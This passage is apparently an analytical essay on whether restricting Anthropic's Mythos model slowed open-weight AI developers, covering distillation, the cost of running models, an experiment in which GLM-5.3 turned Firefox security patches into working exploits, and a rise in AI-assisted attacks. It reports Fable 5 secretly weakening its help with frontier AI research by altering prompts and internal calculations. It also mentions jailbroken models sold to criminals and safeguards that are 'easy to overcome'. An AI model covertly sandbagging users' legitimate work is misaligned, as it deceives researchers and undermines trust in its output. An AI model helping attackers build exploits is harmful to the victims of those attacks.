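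Open models took longer to catch up in attacks on whole networks. In July, K3 averaged 17 steps, while even the early version of Mythos Preview averaged 22. K3.1 Pro has probably closed that gap, about seven months after April. The evidence is indirect, because AISI compared K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 rather than Mythos Preview. But Mythos 5 nearly completes the older 32-step attack on average, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, so it is unlikely to be weaker than Mythos Preview.

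It remains unclear how well open models can write finished exploits for well-protected software, the skill that most worried Anthropic in April. Mythos Preview wrote them for 16 to 18 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, and K3 for none. GLM-5.3 scored higher than K3 on the same test, which suggests that it finished some exploits, but the overall percentage doesn't show how many. Epoch AI has since used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on Firefox from published security fixes, which is easier than finding the flaws from scratch.

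Those who feared in April that open models might come close to Mythos within six months were roughly right. Closed models have since improved. Martin reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have both completed the attack on AISI's hardest network. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed models in 2027.

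## Whether restricting the best models slows open-weight development

Open-weight developers came close to Mythos Preview's hacking skill in about seven months, although the Chinese companies that lead the field were not among those Anthropic allowed to use it. The restriction may still have slowed them. Alarm over a withheld model could lead to rules against open models. Restriction could also leave open-weight developers with less to learn from, or without access to the best tools for AI research. But customers who lose a closed model may switch to an open one.

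### From alarm to policy

In a July discussion with Brand, Lambert called Washington's interest in restricting Chinese open models "downstream of some fear-mongering". But the government had considered such restrictions before Mythos. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List in 2025, which would have barred Americans from accessing their technology without a licence. The department also drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers over supply chains. The White House considered making American companies that host such models liable for security breaches, and two security offices considered a public warning. Officials who feared stifling innovation stopped all four plans.

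Mythos Preview first led the government to plan checks on models before release. By early May, the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting all new AI models, open or closed, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported. Officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the early plans. The resulting order of 2 June provided for federal screening of selected frontier models for up to 30 days before release, according to the Stimson Center. Ten days later, the government used its export powers against a closed American model, Fable 5.

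OpenAI and Anthropic complained about Chinese distillation in February, and the White House took up the complaint in an April memo (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). Yet in June, after two months of alarm about Mythos, the White House was still holding back from putting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms on the Entity List. TechRadar reported that an interagency committee had recommended the listing, but the administration did not want to inflame relations with Beijing.

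Kimi K3 had a quicker effect. Four days after Moonshot announced it, Axios reported that support for a ban was growing again because of stronger Chinese models, fresh fears about cybersecurity, and the departure of officials such as Sriram Krishnan who had resisted restrictions. That week Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for companies that stole technology through distillation. The president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of copying Fable 5 but also defended open models and ordinary distillation (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026)). In August the government was still negotiating any limits on Chinese models separately from its testing framework (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)).

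Mythos therefore led fairly directly to the vetting of powerful models in general, while K3 and rivalry with China revived the proposals against Chinese open models. Lambert is partly right, because cybersecurity fears, which Mythos had done much to raise, helped revive those proposals. But the fears were about what Mythos could do, and officials in Washington would probably have become alarmed even if Anthropic had sold it to everyone instead of withholding it, since OpenAI began selling a model with broadly similar abilities within weeks.

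One of Axios' unnamed sources said that every three to five months, leading AI companies or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models. That would support the suspicion that their motives are commercial, though Amodei denies that Anthropic ever sought a ban. It would also mean the lobbying did not depend on Mythos.

By early December none of this had produced a general American ban on open weights, but the threat of one could still do harm. Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that Chinese companies first published their weights to win users, attention and feedback, especially around San Francisco. Those companies would have less reason to publish if pressure from Washington drove American customers away.

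So far the largest changes have been towards releasing weights. Alibaba had stopped releasing the weights of its leading models earlier in 2026, but within days of K3's announcement it promised to publish those of Qwen3.8 Max. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, suspected that President Xi's speech in favour of openness was the reason. The clearest case of concern about hacking delaying an open release is GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai held back for about two weeks.

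### How one model learns from another

Restriction could also slow open developers by denying them the best models' outputs to train on. A developer first trains a model to predict ordinary text, then makes it useful in two further stages.

In the first stage, the model imitates examples. For instance, a stronger model repairs a program that fails a test, and the developer records its reasoning, the commands it ran and the corrected code. The developer then trains its own model to predict that record, one token at a time. Most distillation happens at this stage. The developer's model picks up the stronger model's habits as well as its skills, which is why some Chinese models have identified themselves as Claude. Lambert says developers usually collect around a million prompts with good answers. He says that Chinese developers have to trick American services into revealing the reasoning, and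 that the answers would be very hard to train on without it.

The next stage, reinforcement learning, works by trial and error. The model attempts the repair many times, a program runs the test on each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely. The model no longer needs to copy a teacher and may eventually outperform the one it had. The blogger addxorrol (2026) attributes most of the past year's progress in coding and mathematics to this method, but notes that the model must start with some small chance of solving the problem.

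Because of that condition, imitation can matter more than the amount of data suggests. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a batch of 16 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of containing a success to learn from. If examples from a stronger model raise its success rate to one in twenty, the chance rises to 56%. A small number of borrowed examples could therefore be enough for the model to keep improving by learning from its own successes.

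### How much distillation explains

Thompson and Lambert disagree about whether the growth of reinforcement learning has made distillation more valuable. Thompson thinks it has, because Chinese companies can use American models as teachers instead of building practice tasks from scratch. Lambert replied in *How distillation is used today* that distillation matters less as trial and error accounts for more of a model's final ability. He took Thompson to mean that Chinese companies were paying to use the strongest American models to grade their own models' attempts, which he considered too slow and expensive.

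A rough calculation supports Lambert on the grading. He recalled a large training run with 20 to 40 million attempts. If GPT-5.6 Sol graded 30 million attempts of 100,000 tokens each, it would process 3 trillion input tokens. At its listed price of $5 per million, that would cost $15 million, excluding output. A well-funded company could pay that, but would find it hard to hide so much traffic from the provider. Anthropic has said that DeepSeek and others used Claude for this kind of work, but Lambert describes the samples as very small.

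He does think that imitation helps when a model enters a field where American companies are far ahead, such as research-level physics, and that it might save a developer a few months there. But training on the strongest model's answers doesn't always produce the best results. Researchers who publish their training data have repeatedly tried using answers from newer models in place of older ones and failed to train better models, for reasons nobody fully understands. Brand added that companies with better evidence are unlikely to publish it, because they would have to reveal how they got the data. Lambert and Brand argued that if copying were enough, anyone could catch up with K3 by training on its answers.

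Amodei gives distillation a larger role. In Anthropic's July statement, he wrote that it takes much less computing power than training from scratch, so it lets China partly evade American controls on chips. He thought it could bring the best Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones, but not level with them. Both men think distillation can save months, but they differ over whether it does so in all fields or mainly in those new to the student model.

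Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), published on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, tried to put a number on the saving. It drew on several experiments:

- When DeepSeek used its R1 model to teach smaller Qwen models, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, against R1's 79.8%. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9%.
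- The American open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training data. Distillation was only one of the methods behind it, so it can explain at most that much of the saving.
- About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. Epoch AI thought the Chinese company MiniMax might have collected 100 billion from Claude.

Epoch AI called this evidence patchy and guessed that distillation could cut the computing power needed several-fold, a larger reduction than Lambert's account suggests. But the experiments mostly involved small models or fairly early reasoning models, where imitation contributes more to performance. Epoch AI accepted Lambert's point that a strong reasoning model still needs its own reinforcement learning, and warned that distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks and worse elsewhere.

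The American government went much further in September, when the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies called the practice "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The companies had reportedly made millions of requests and spread them across accounts and platforms to avoid detection. If Epoch AI's figure for R1 is a guide, the billions of tokens exchanged were enough to be useful, but the amount a company collected doesn't show how much its models improved.

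*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports the findings of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them to make 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to improve an Alibaba model. They also warned that too much distillation could make developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security reported that Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, also called it "part of the reason".

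The documents are strong evidence that distillation is common in China, but only weak evidence that it depends on the newest American models. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at the same university and the delivery company Meituan still used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to teach a smaller model how to organise programming work, so withholding the latest model would not have affected that project.

#### What withholding Mythos took away

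The agencies' advisory lists Fable 5 among 18 American models that Moonshot distilled to train K2 and K3, but Lambert, like Masnick, doubted that Moonshot had had time to learn much from Fable 5. Fable 5 was on sale for about 18 of the 100 days between the announcements of Mythos Preview and K3, and 15 of those 18 days fell just before K3 appeared. Both accounts may be true, because Moonshot could have used some of Fable 5's answers late in training. But Fable 5 can hardly have been the main source of K3's ability.

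Restriction therefore deprived Moonshot of a teacher model for most of that time, yet Moonshot still produced the open model that came closest to the closed frontier in 2026. It might have come closer with free use of Mythos. Lambert himself says imitation helps most in fields where the closed models are far ahead. Writing exploits for well-protected software was such a field in April, and open models have been slow to catch up in it. Fable 5's safeguards continued to block most requests for such exploits. If these limits slowed open developers, they did so in the skill that Anthropic wanted to keep from attackers. Open developers could still improve their models' exploit writing by other means, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

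American open-weight developers may lose more than Chinese ones. Thompson pointed out that the American developers have to respect the terms of service of OpenAI and Anthropic, which restrict the use of those companies' models to build competitors. So they learn from Chinese open models. Thinking Machines, an American company that released its first open model in July, used Chinese models to start its reinforcement learning. A ban on Chinese open models would deprive such a company of models it can legally learn from.

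### Fable 5's limits on AI research

Anthropic also limited how much Fable 5 would help people build rival models, to avoid speeding up less careful developers. The document published with the model, which Stratechery quotes, describes safeguards against "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. The safeguards covered the systems that prepare and run the first stage of training, the software that spreads training over many machines, and the design of AI chips.

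These limits were secret at first. Fable 5 passed requests about hacking to a weaker model. It answered requests covered by these limits itself, but Anthropic made it less effective, for example by altering the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal calculations. The Stimson Center's account mistakenly describes the hidden safeguard as one against distillation.

Researchers accused Anthropic of secret sabotage. Fortune (2026) reported that they expected a tool either to do what they asked or to tell them it wouldn't. A hidden limit is especially harmful in research because, when an experiment fails, the researcher can't tell whether the idea was bad or the model gave weakened help. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, also objected to Anthropic's reasoning, arguing that if the company wanted to slow down the frontier, it should stop using its own best model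 for frontier research and let everyone else use it (Fortune, 2026).

After Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible, it openly sent requests about frontier development to Opus 4.8. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this kind of refusal altogether. Andrew Ng agreed in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026). He compared the rule to Microsoft forbidding people to use its tools to write competing software, and pointed out that Anthropic had itself benefited from openly published research.

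This is the best-documented harm to other developers, because Anthropic admitted what it was doing. Its effect on open models was probably small. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those organisations could include the ones that build competing models, so the percentages may understate the effect. But they could still use Opus 4.8, OpenAI's models or their own, and the hidden version lasted only days. The rule applied equally to closed competitors.

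The harm could grow as AI does more AI research. In April, Epoch AI judged the benefit to companies of using their best models in their own research to be "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected that to change within a few years. A company that kept such a model to itself would then pull further ahead each year, even if its competitors had the same number of chips.

### The move to open models in June

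Restriction can also help open models by making closed ones look unreliable. A US government export order had this effect in June, when it led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5. Anthropic's own decision to restrict Mythos Preview in April did not, because the public had never had access to that model.

When Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after the order, its founder, Jie Tang, announced that "Frontier Intelligence Belongs to Everyone", according to tutorialoflife's *GLM-5.2 Hits 1M Context and Lands in Claude Code for $18* (2026). The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) said the selling point was certainty of supply, but noted that customers must pay for the computers and handle safety themselves. Ng wrote that governments, including American allies, were already discussing alternatives.

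Z.ai must have finished GLM-5.2 before the order, so the order can't have prompted its development. But it gave Z.ai an unusually good argument for a model the company was about to release anyway.

Some figures suggest that customers did switch. The marketplace OpenRouter handled about 24 trillion tokens in the first full week of June. The weekly total rose to 29 trillion when Fable 5 was released and then withdrawn, and to 32 trillion when Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights. It stayed at that level for the rest of the month. An analysis of the daily data found that Anthropic's share shrank over the month and GLM gained the share it lost.

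These figures don't show how many customers left because of the withdrawal. Total traffic was growing, so Anthropic's share could fall even if its own traffic held steady. Most Claude users probably don't go through OpenRouter, as Epoch AI had noted, so the marketplace's figures are a poor measure of Anthropic's business as a whole. Anyone who lost Fable 5 could also go back to Opus 4.8.

GLM-5.2 was also cheap and good at programming. Lambert had already predicted an "explosion in usage" once open models became as useful for coding as Opus 4.5, and he thought GLM-5.2 had reached that point (Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*). Usage would therefore probably have jumped in June even if Washington had not intervened. The withdrawal plausibly added to the increase, but no available figure separates its effect from that of the model's own appeal.

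Gaining customers doesn't necessarily improve a developer's models. Customers bring money and feedback, but serving them takes chips that the developer could otherwise use for training. Moonshot gained so many customers after K3 that it temporarily had to stop accepting subscriptions.

### Computing power, talent and cost

Epoch AI considers computing power the most important influence on which companies can compete at the frontier. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI considered how companies that spend less could make up the difference, and found only distillation convincing.

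It argued that they were unlikely to invent better methods, since richer companies can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after allowing for lower prices in China. Copying other companies' methods helps and can be fast. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But richer companies can copy too, especially from competitors that publish their models.

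Restricting a model's release does little to stop competitors from pursuing the same capabilities, because once one company shows that something is possible, others know it is worth pursuing. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview but gave competitors that information by announcing in detail what the model could do.

By Epoch AI's rough figures, a company with a tenth of a rival's computing power would still be at a disadvantage of more than three to one if distillation cut its costs by two thirds. Ending distillation completely would widen the gap to ten to one at most. Withholding a single model would have a much smaller effect, because the company could still learn from all the others.

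Epoch AI wrote this before K3 came out. It thought the gap between American and Chinese companies was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but K3 narrowed it in July, at least for a time. Lambert attributes the model mainly to good engineering. Moonshot said that changes to the model's design and training had made it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing power into ability. University researchers had developed and published many of the ideas behind one of those changes. Lambert also suspects that Chinese companies get more out of each dollar, partly because their researchers cost less and partly because catching up is cheaper than finding the way first. Epoch AI had treated the same salary difference as a sign that the best researchers go to America, and neither it nor Lambert has evidence that settles the matter.

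The supply of chips had probably improved too. Lambert and Brand believed that Chinese companies had gained much more access to American chips over the previous six to nine months, through smuggling or by renting machines in countries such as Malaysia. In July the Commerce Department was formally investigating whether Moonshot and others had such access, Schwartz reported in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*. Chinese chips were also becoming good enough for training. Z.ai reportedly trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*. Because Chinese companies had fewer customers than OpenAI or Anthropic, they could also use a larger share of their chips for training.

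Developers steadily released strong open models after April, which contradicts the idea that open development depends on access to the latest closed model. It doesn't prove that restriction had no effect, because many other factors influence the pace of open development. US chip controls, which the government said in November it would tighten again, are likely to slow Chinese developers more than anything Anthropic has withheld, because they limit every stage of training.

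That comparison could change if restricted release became permanent. Epoch AI pointed out that leading companies could keep their strongest models for themselves or a few customers, which would make it hard for poorer companies to keep up through distillation. Open-weight developers would then have to learn from weaker models, while the leading companies used the strongest ones to build the next generation.

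## What attackers gain from downloadable models

By the autumn of 2026, attackers could download models that came close to Mythos Preview in several hacking tests. Attackers benefit only if they can afford to run the models and the models' skills work on real targets. In April, Lambert had argued that the size and cost of such a model would prevent most attackers from using it.

### The cost of a private copy

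Lambert based his estimate of about 100 H100 chips and $10,000 a day on a model with 8 trillion parameters, his guess at the size of Mythos. Open-weight developers got close to Mythos's skill with much smaller models. Kimi K3 has about a third as many parameters, and its weights take up 1.56 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 20 chips can just hold the weights, and 24 leave some memory for running the model. At the $100 per chip per day that Lambert's figures imply, running a private copy of K3 on 24 chips would cost about $2,400 a day, roughly a quarter of his estimate.

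GLM-5.3 is smaller than K3 and should cost less to run, yet it is much better at building exploits. In *GLM-5.3* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert asked how "such a small model" could match the leading public American models, and thought the simplest explanation was that Z.ai is very good at what it does. Model size is therefore less of an obstacle to attackers than it seemed in April.

Most attackers don't need a private copy, because they can rent access from a hosting company and pay only for the tokens they use. AISI's attempts on its simulated network cost about $46 each with GLM-5.2, so $10,000 would pay for more than 200. Several hosts were offering K3 as soon as Moonshot published its weights. This contradicts Lambert's claim in Interconnects that people couldn't run a leading system through a "self-service cloud portal", though he was right that they couldn't run one on a laptop.

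An attacker who rents access to a model gives up some privacy. The host can read and record requests, close the account and give the records to the police. To avoid that, the attacker has to pay for a private copy, at $2,400 a day. Lambert's argument still partly holds here, because that is a lot for a petty criminal, but it is not much for a ransomware gang, which may need the model for only a day or two.

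Criminals can also buy jailbroken models, custom models and AI-powered hacking on underground markets, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (July 2026). The researchers Axios interviewed thought that criminals had held back from using AI because it was expensive, access was restricted and they had no reason to change their old methods, but that all these barriers were starting to fall.

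### Models that fit on a gaming computer

An attacker who could run a good enough model at home would not need a hosting company or rented chips. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a top gaming chip that then cost under $2,500, could run open models as good as the best models available 6 to 12 months earlier.

To get this result, Epoch AI first worked out the largest model that fits in the chip's memory. A model with 40 billion parameters needs just under 30 gigabytes: about 20 for the parameters, if each takes up about half a byte, 6.6 for the text the model is working on and about 2 for other software. Epoch AI then drew one trend line through the scores of the best open models within that limit and another through the scores of the best models of any kind. On average, the lines were about seven months apart on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, just over six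 on the Artificial Analysis index and just over 12 in a ranking based on users' preferences.

Those figures probably overstate how useful small models are for hacking. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. It also assumed that the model handles only about 8,000 tokens of text at a time. With 20,000 tokens, a common length for a reasoning model's answer, the text takes up 15 gigabytes of memory, which by the same arithmetic leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters. A long attack would need more memory than a test question because the model has to keep track of passwords and earlier steps.

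It is unclear whether the finding still holds, because the data end in August 2025 and Epoch AI has not published a newer study of consumer hardware. If the same lag applied to hacking, a gaming computer could run a model as good as Mythos Preview sometime between October 2026 and April 2027. The open models known to be near that level are far too large for a gaming computer. K3 has 70 times as many parameters as Epoch AI's limit. GLM-5.3 is a further trained version of GLM-5.2, which the developer okuvshynov tested in *GLM 5.2*, found "way too slow to run locally" and rented from a host instead.

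Small models can already do part of the work, though with many false alarms, as clearbluejar's tests on a consumer graphics card showed. Bruce Schneier expects them to improve. His Schneier on Security post *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* argues that the big AI companies' safeguards won't work in the long term because people will have smaller and cheaper open models, including some on their own computers. His forecast is reasonable, but for now an attacker who wants the best open model for hacking has to rent computing power.

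### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

A patch can reveal the flaw it repairs. Mozilla develops the Firefox browser in public, so security fixes appear in the source code before users receive them. Mozilla describes these fixes as ordinary improvements, but anyone who recognises one has some days to attack people who still run the old version. Security researchers call this period the patch gap.

Few attackers used to have the time and expertise to exploit the flaws revealed by public fixes before those fixes reached users. In October 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) described an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this work for them. The researchers wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. According to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026), they gave the model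 a copy of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information public on the day that version came out. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, and gave it no further help.

The model had to produce a web page that would read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. Such an attack could steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. It identified the security fixes, selected which flaws to use, and diagnosed failed attempts before trying something else. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12.

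The human help came before the model started. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early tests and building a realistic offline environment. A criminal starting from nothing would have to do some of this too, so $1,000 is the cost of one more attack once the set-up exists. But only one person has to build the set-up, and if that person shares or sells it, every later user pays the lower price.

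Six successes out of six may also overstate how dependable the model is. The attacks on the most recent versions all needed a second, unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's other protections. Epoch AI reported that flaw, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make similar attacks harder. They also spent about $100,000 on attacks against Google's Chrome, none of which worked, but they don't consider this strong evidence that better instructions or a stronger open model would fail.

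The experiment ended once the file was stolen. A real attacker would also have to bring victims to the page and use the stolen data before anyone noticed. This kind of attack requires fast machines as well as the weights, because Firefox now ships updates every week. On a home computer that ran the model at a tenth of the speed, an attack that took 12 to 48 hours would take 5 to 20 days, and the fix would often have reached users by then.

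Closed models could do similar work before open ones. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox patches. This result can't be compared directly with GLM-5.3's, because Anthropic counted successes per patch, while GLM-5.3 could choose among all the fixes waiting for release. Mythos Preview also built 8 complete attacks from 21 patches for Windows, whose source code is not public. Epoch AI has not tried open models on closed-source software. Anthropic said its publicly available models could build some of these exploits too, but only with their safeguards turned off.

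Epoch AI ran its experiment with GLM-5.3 through commercial services, including Z.ai's own, and no provider refused or interrupted the work. The researchers had described it as a security exercise, which an attacker could do just as easily. The hosts' ability to watch their customers, an attacker's chief drawback in renting a model, therefore gave no protection. The experiment is good evidence that the release of GLM-5.3 put a skill within reach of people who could not have got it from Mythos Preview, but it doesn't show that any criminal has used it.

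### The attacks of autumn 2026

For most of the summer, the feared attacks did not appear in the public record. Software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* on 22 September that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Lambert said much the same in early October.

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Victims in several sectors had suffered anything from outages to intruders taking control of their systems, according to Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a model search a target for weaknesses and try to exploit them by itself. Security professionals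 had built these frameworks to test their clients' defences. The NCSC wrote that attackers were combining them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to closed models.

These frameworks supply the harness, one of Lambert's three ingredients. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC named Artex as the most prominent of six frameworks. Attackers reportedly used Artex to break into the European Commission's systems in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. Since harnesses were widely available and attackers could rent computing power, the only other ingredient they needed was the weights, which several developers had published.

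Reports from elsewhere suggest the same. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, so the daily rate had risen about eightfold. Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count is not limited to those, and one break-in at a shared supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

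The NCSC thought that AI had changed the speed, persistence and cost of attacks, but had not given attackers new kinds of attack. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the agents' tools offered nothing that a typical attacker could not already get. A model can check every machine an organisation has on the internet, and can find in minutes a forgotten key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. This activity is noisy, which helps defenders detect it, although the NCSC warned that later frameworks might be stealthier. It judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

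That judgment is reassuring for organisations that follow good practice, but many don't, so it is a weaker guide to the total harm. The NCSC's own chief executive, Richard Horne, said the threat was growing because attackers could now exploit at scale weaknesses that organisations had previously tolerated. A town with many unlocked doors may have few burglaries while burglars have to try each door by hand. If they get a machine that tries every door each night, the advice to lock doors is still correct, but burglaries will rise until people follow it.

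Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) cites figures from the security firm VulnCheck showing that researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, and that the share attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%. The great majority of flaws that AI helps to uncover are therefore never used against anyone, as far as VulnCheck can tell. But 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400 flaws, and because the total more than doubled in a year while the share stayed steady, the number of exploited flaws more than doubled too. The figure also doesn't measure how many victims there were, and a single flaw can let attackers into thousands of organisations.

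### Why it is hard to tell which model an attacker used

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, and the NCSC dates the rise from September, but this timing doesn't show that the release caused the rise. Moonshot had released K3 a month before GLM-5.3, the frameworks were spreading, and the NCSC mentions resold closed models alongside open ones without saying how often attackers used either.

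Victims usually can't tell which model an attacker used, because the commands and network traffic they see look much the same whichever model produced them. Hugging Face, for example, could not tell whose model had attacked it in July. Analysts used to identify hacking groups partly by their favourite tools, but some told Johnson that attackers increasingly have new software written for each target, which makes that method less useful.

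Records of what attackers do would help more, and these are much better for closed models. Anthropic analysed 832 of the accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Their owners had used Claude at every stage of an attack, from exploring the target to doing the damage. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic can see misuse only of its own models, and that more skilled attackers may choose open ones to avoid being watched. Nobody keeps a comparable record of what people do with private copies of open models.

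A simple count of known cases will therefore overstate the share of attacks that rely on closed models. But it would also be wrong to assume that open models are behind every attack whose source is unknown. The 832 accounts show that attackers got a good deal of help from a closed model with safeguards before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to Mishcon de Reya's summary, Anthropic found signs that AI was already letting unskilled attackers work at the level of much more capable ones.

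Investigators sometimes learn which model an attacker used. Eric Loui of CrowdStrike told a conference in November that his company was tracking dozens of groups that let AI agents make decisions, and that models such as China's DeepSeek had worked well enough for many of them. "These are older models, the safeguards are easy to overcome," he said. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked an AI agent for a way in, giving it almost no other instructions. The agent found and exploited a common kind of database flaw within 90 minutes.

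Loui's account supports the claim that downloadable models help real attackers, but it is weaker support for withholding the weights of new models. If an older DeepSeek model and a good harness were enough, the attackers would have had what they needed even if Z.ai had never published GLM-5.3. An earlier NCSC assessment had predicted that most hacking groups would use or adapt existing commercial and open-source models.

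### Evidence that would isolate open weights

To show that an attack depended on open weights, and not just on AI in general, investigators would have to establish both that the attacker used an open model and what the attacker would have done without it. The second question is one of marginal risk. Suppose investigators examine 100 attacks and find that 60 used a newly released open model. If 45 of those would have worked just as well with an older open model, and in another 10 the attacker would have bought resold access to a closed one, only five attacks depended on the new release.

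Researchers could count the attacks that used each model by examining attackers' machines, if police seized enough of them, or hosting companies' records. The sample would have to be representative, because careless attackers are easier to catch and may prefer different models. To estimate what attackers could have done without the new open model, researchers could repeat the attacks on copies of the victims' systems, using older open models and closed models with their safeguards on. If only the new open model succeeded, its release probably helped the attackers.

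A crackdown on the illegal resellers would be another test of how much attackers depend on closed models. If attacks fell after OpenAI and Anthropic cut off most of the resold access, attackers must have been relying heavily on closed models. If attacks continued at the same rate, attackers had probably switched to open models or had been using them all along. The result would be less reliable than an experiment's, since a new model or framework released in the same month might also affect the number of attacks.

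The kind of attack may be the most useful clue to whether open weights are helping attackers. Checking websites for well-known weaknesses doesn't require a model as capable as Mythos Preview, so an increase in such attacks is weak evidence that attackers are using the newest weights. Building a working attack on an up-to-date browser within two days of a fix takes unusual skill. If groups that had never shown that skill began to use it after August, and closed models' safeguards still blocked such requests, open weights would be the most likely explanation. The attacks that the NCSC described in November used only known weaknesses, so they do not fit that pattern.

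## Whether a head start helps defenders

By restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave defenders about five to seven months before attackers could download models close to it. Whether the delay was worth it depends on how much defenders fixed in that time and how many of the fixes were installed on the machines that needed them.

### What Project Glasswing offered, and to whom

The launch group also included Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Palo Alto Networks and the bank JPMorganChase. Most were large companies with their own security staff. They and the 40 or so other organisations could use Mythos Preview to search their own code and the open-source code they relied on. Anthropic's $100 million came as credits for using the model, so it paid for searching but not for engineers to make repairs. After the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million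 output tokens.

Open-source groups received the $4 million in cash. According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, $2.5 million went to the security initiatives Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. By November, Anthropic had reported flaws to 680 open-source projects. Split equally, the $4 million would give each project less than $6,000. Volunteers maintain many of these projects and had to fit the repairs around their other work.

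The first group left out much of the infrastructure that people most fear losing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged in June that power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware had not been well represented. The company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries but did not name them, CyberScoop noted. CMS, citing Politico, wrote in April that European officials had also had little part in the early discussions. After the expansion, the programme had about 200 organisations, while Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools.

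### From discovery to installation

Suppose a free program that thousands of companies use to read image files contains a serious flaw. After someone finds it, a second person has to reproduce it to make sure that it is real and not already known. The maintainers then receive a private report, write and test a fix, and release a new version. Finally, each company has to install that version, often after checking that it doesn't break anything else. In this invented timetable, AI greatly speeds up the first step:

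| Step | Days without AI | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | 90 | 1 |
| Checking it | 5 | 30 |
| Reporting it and getting a reply | 5 | 10 |
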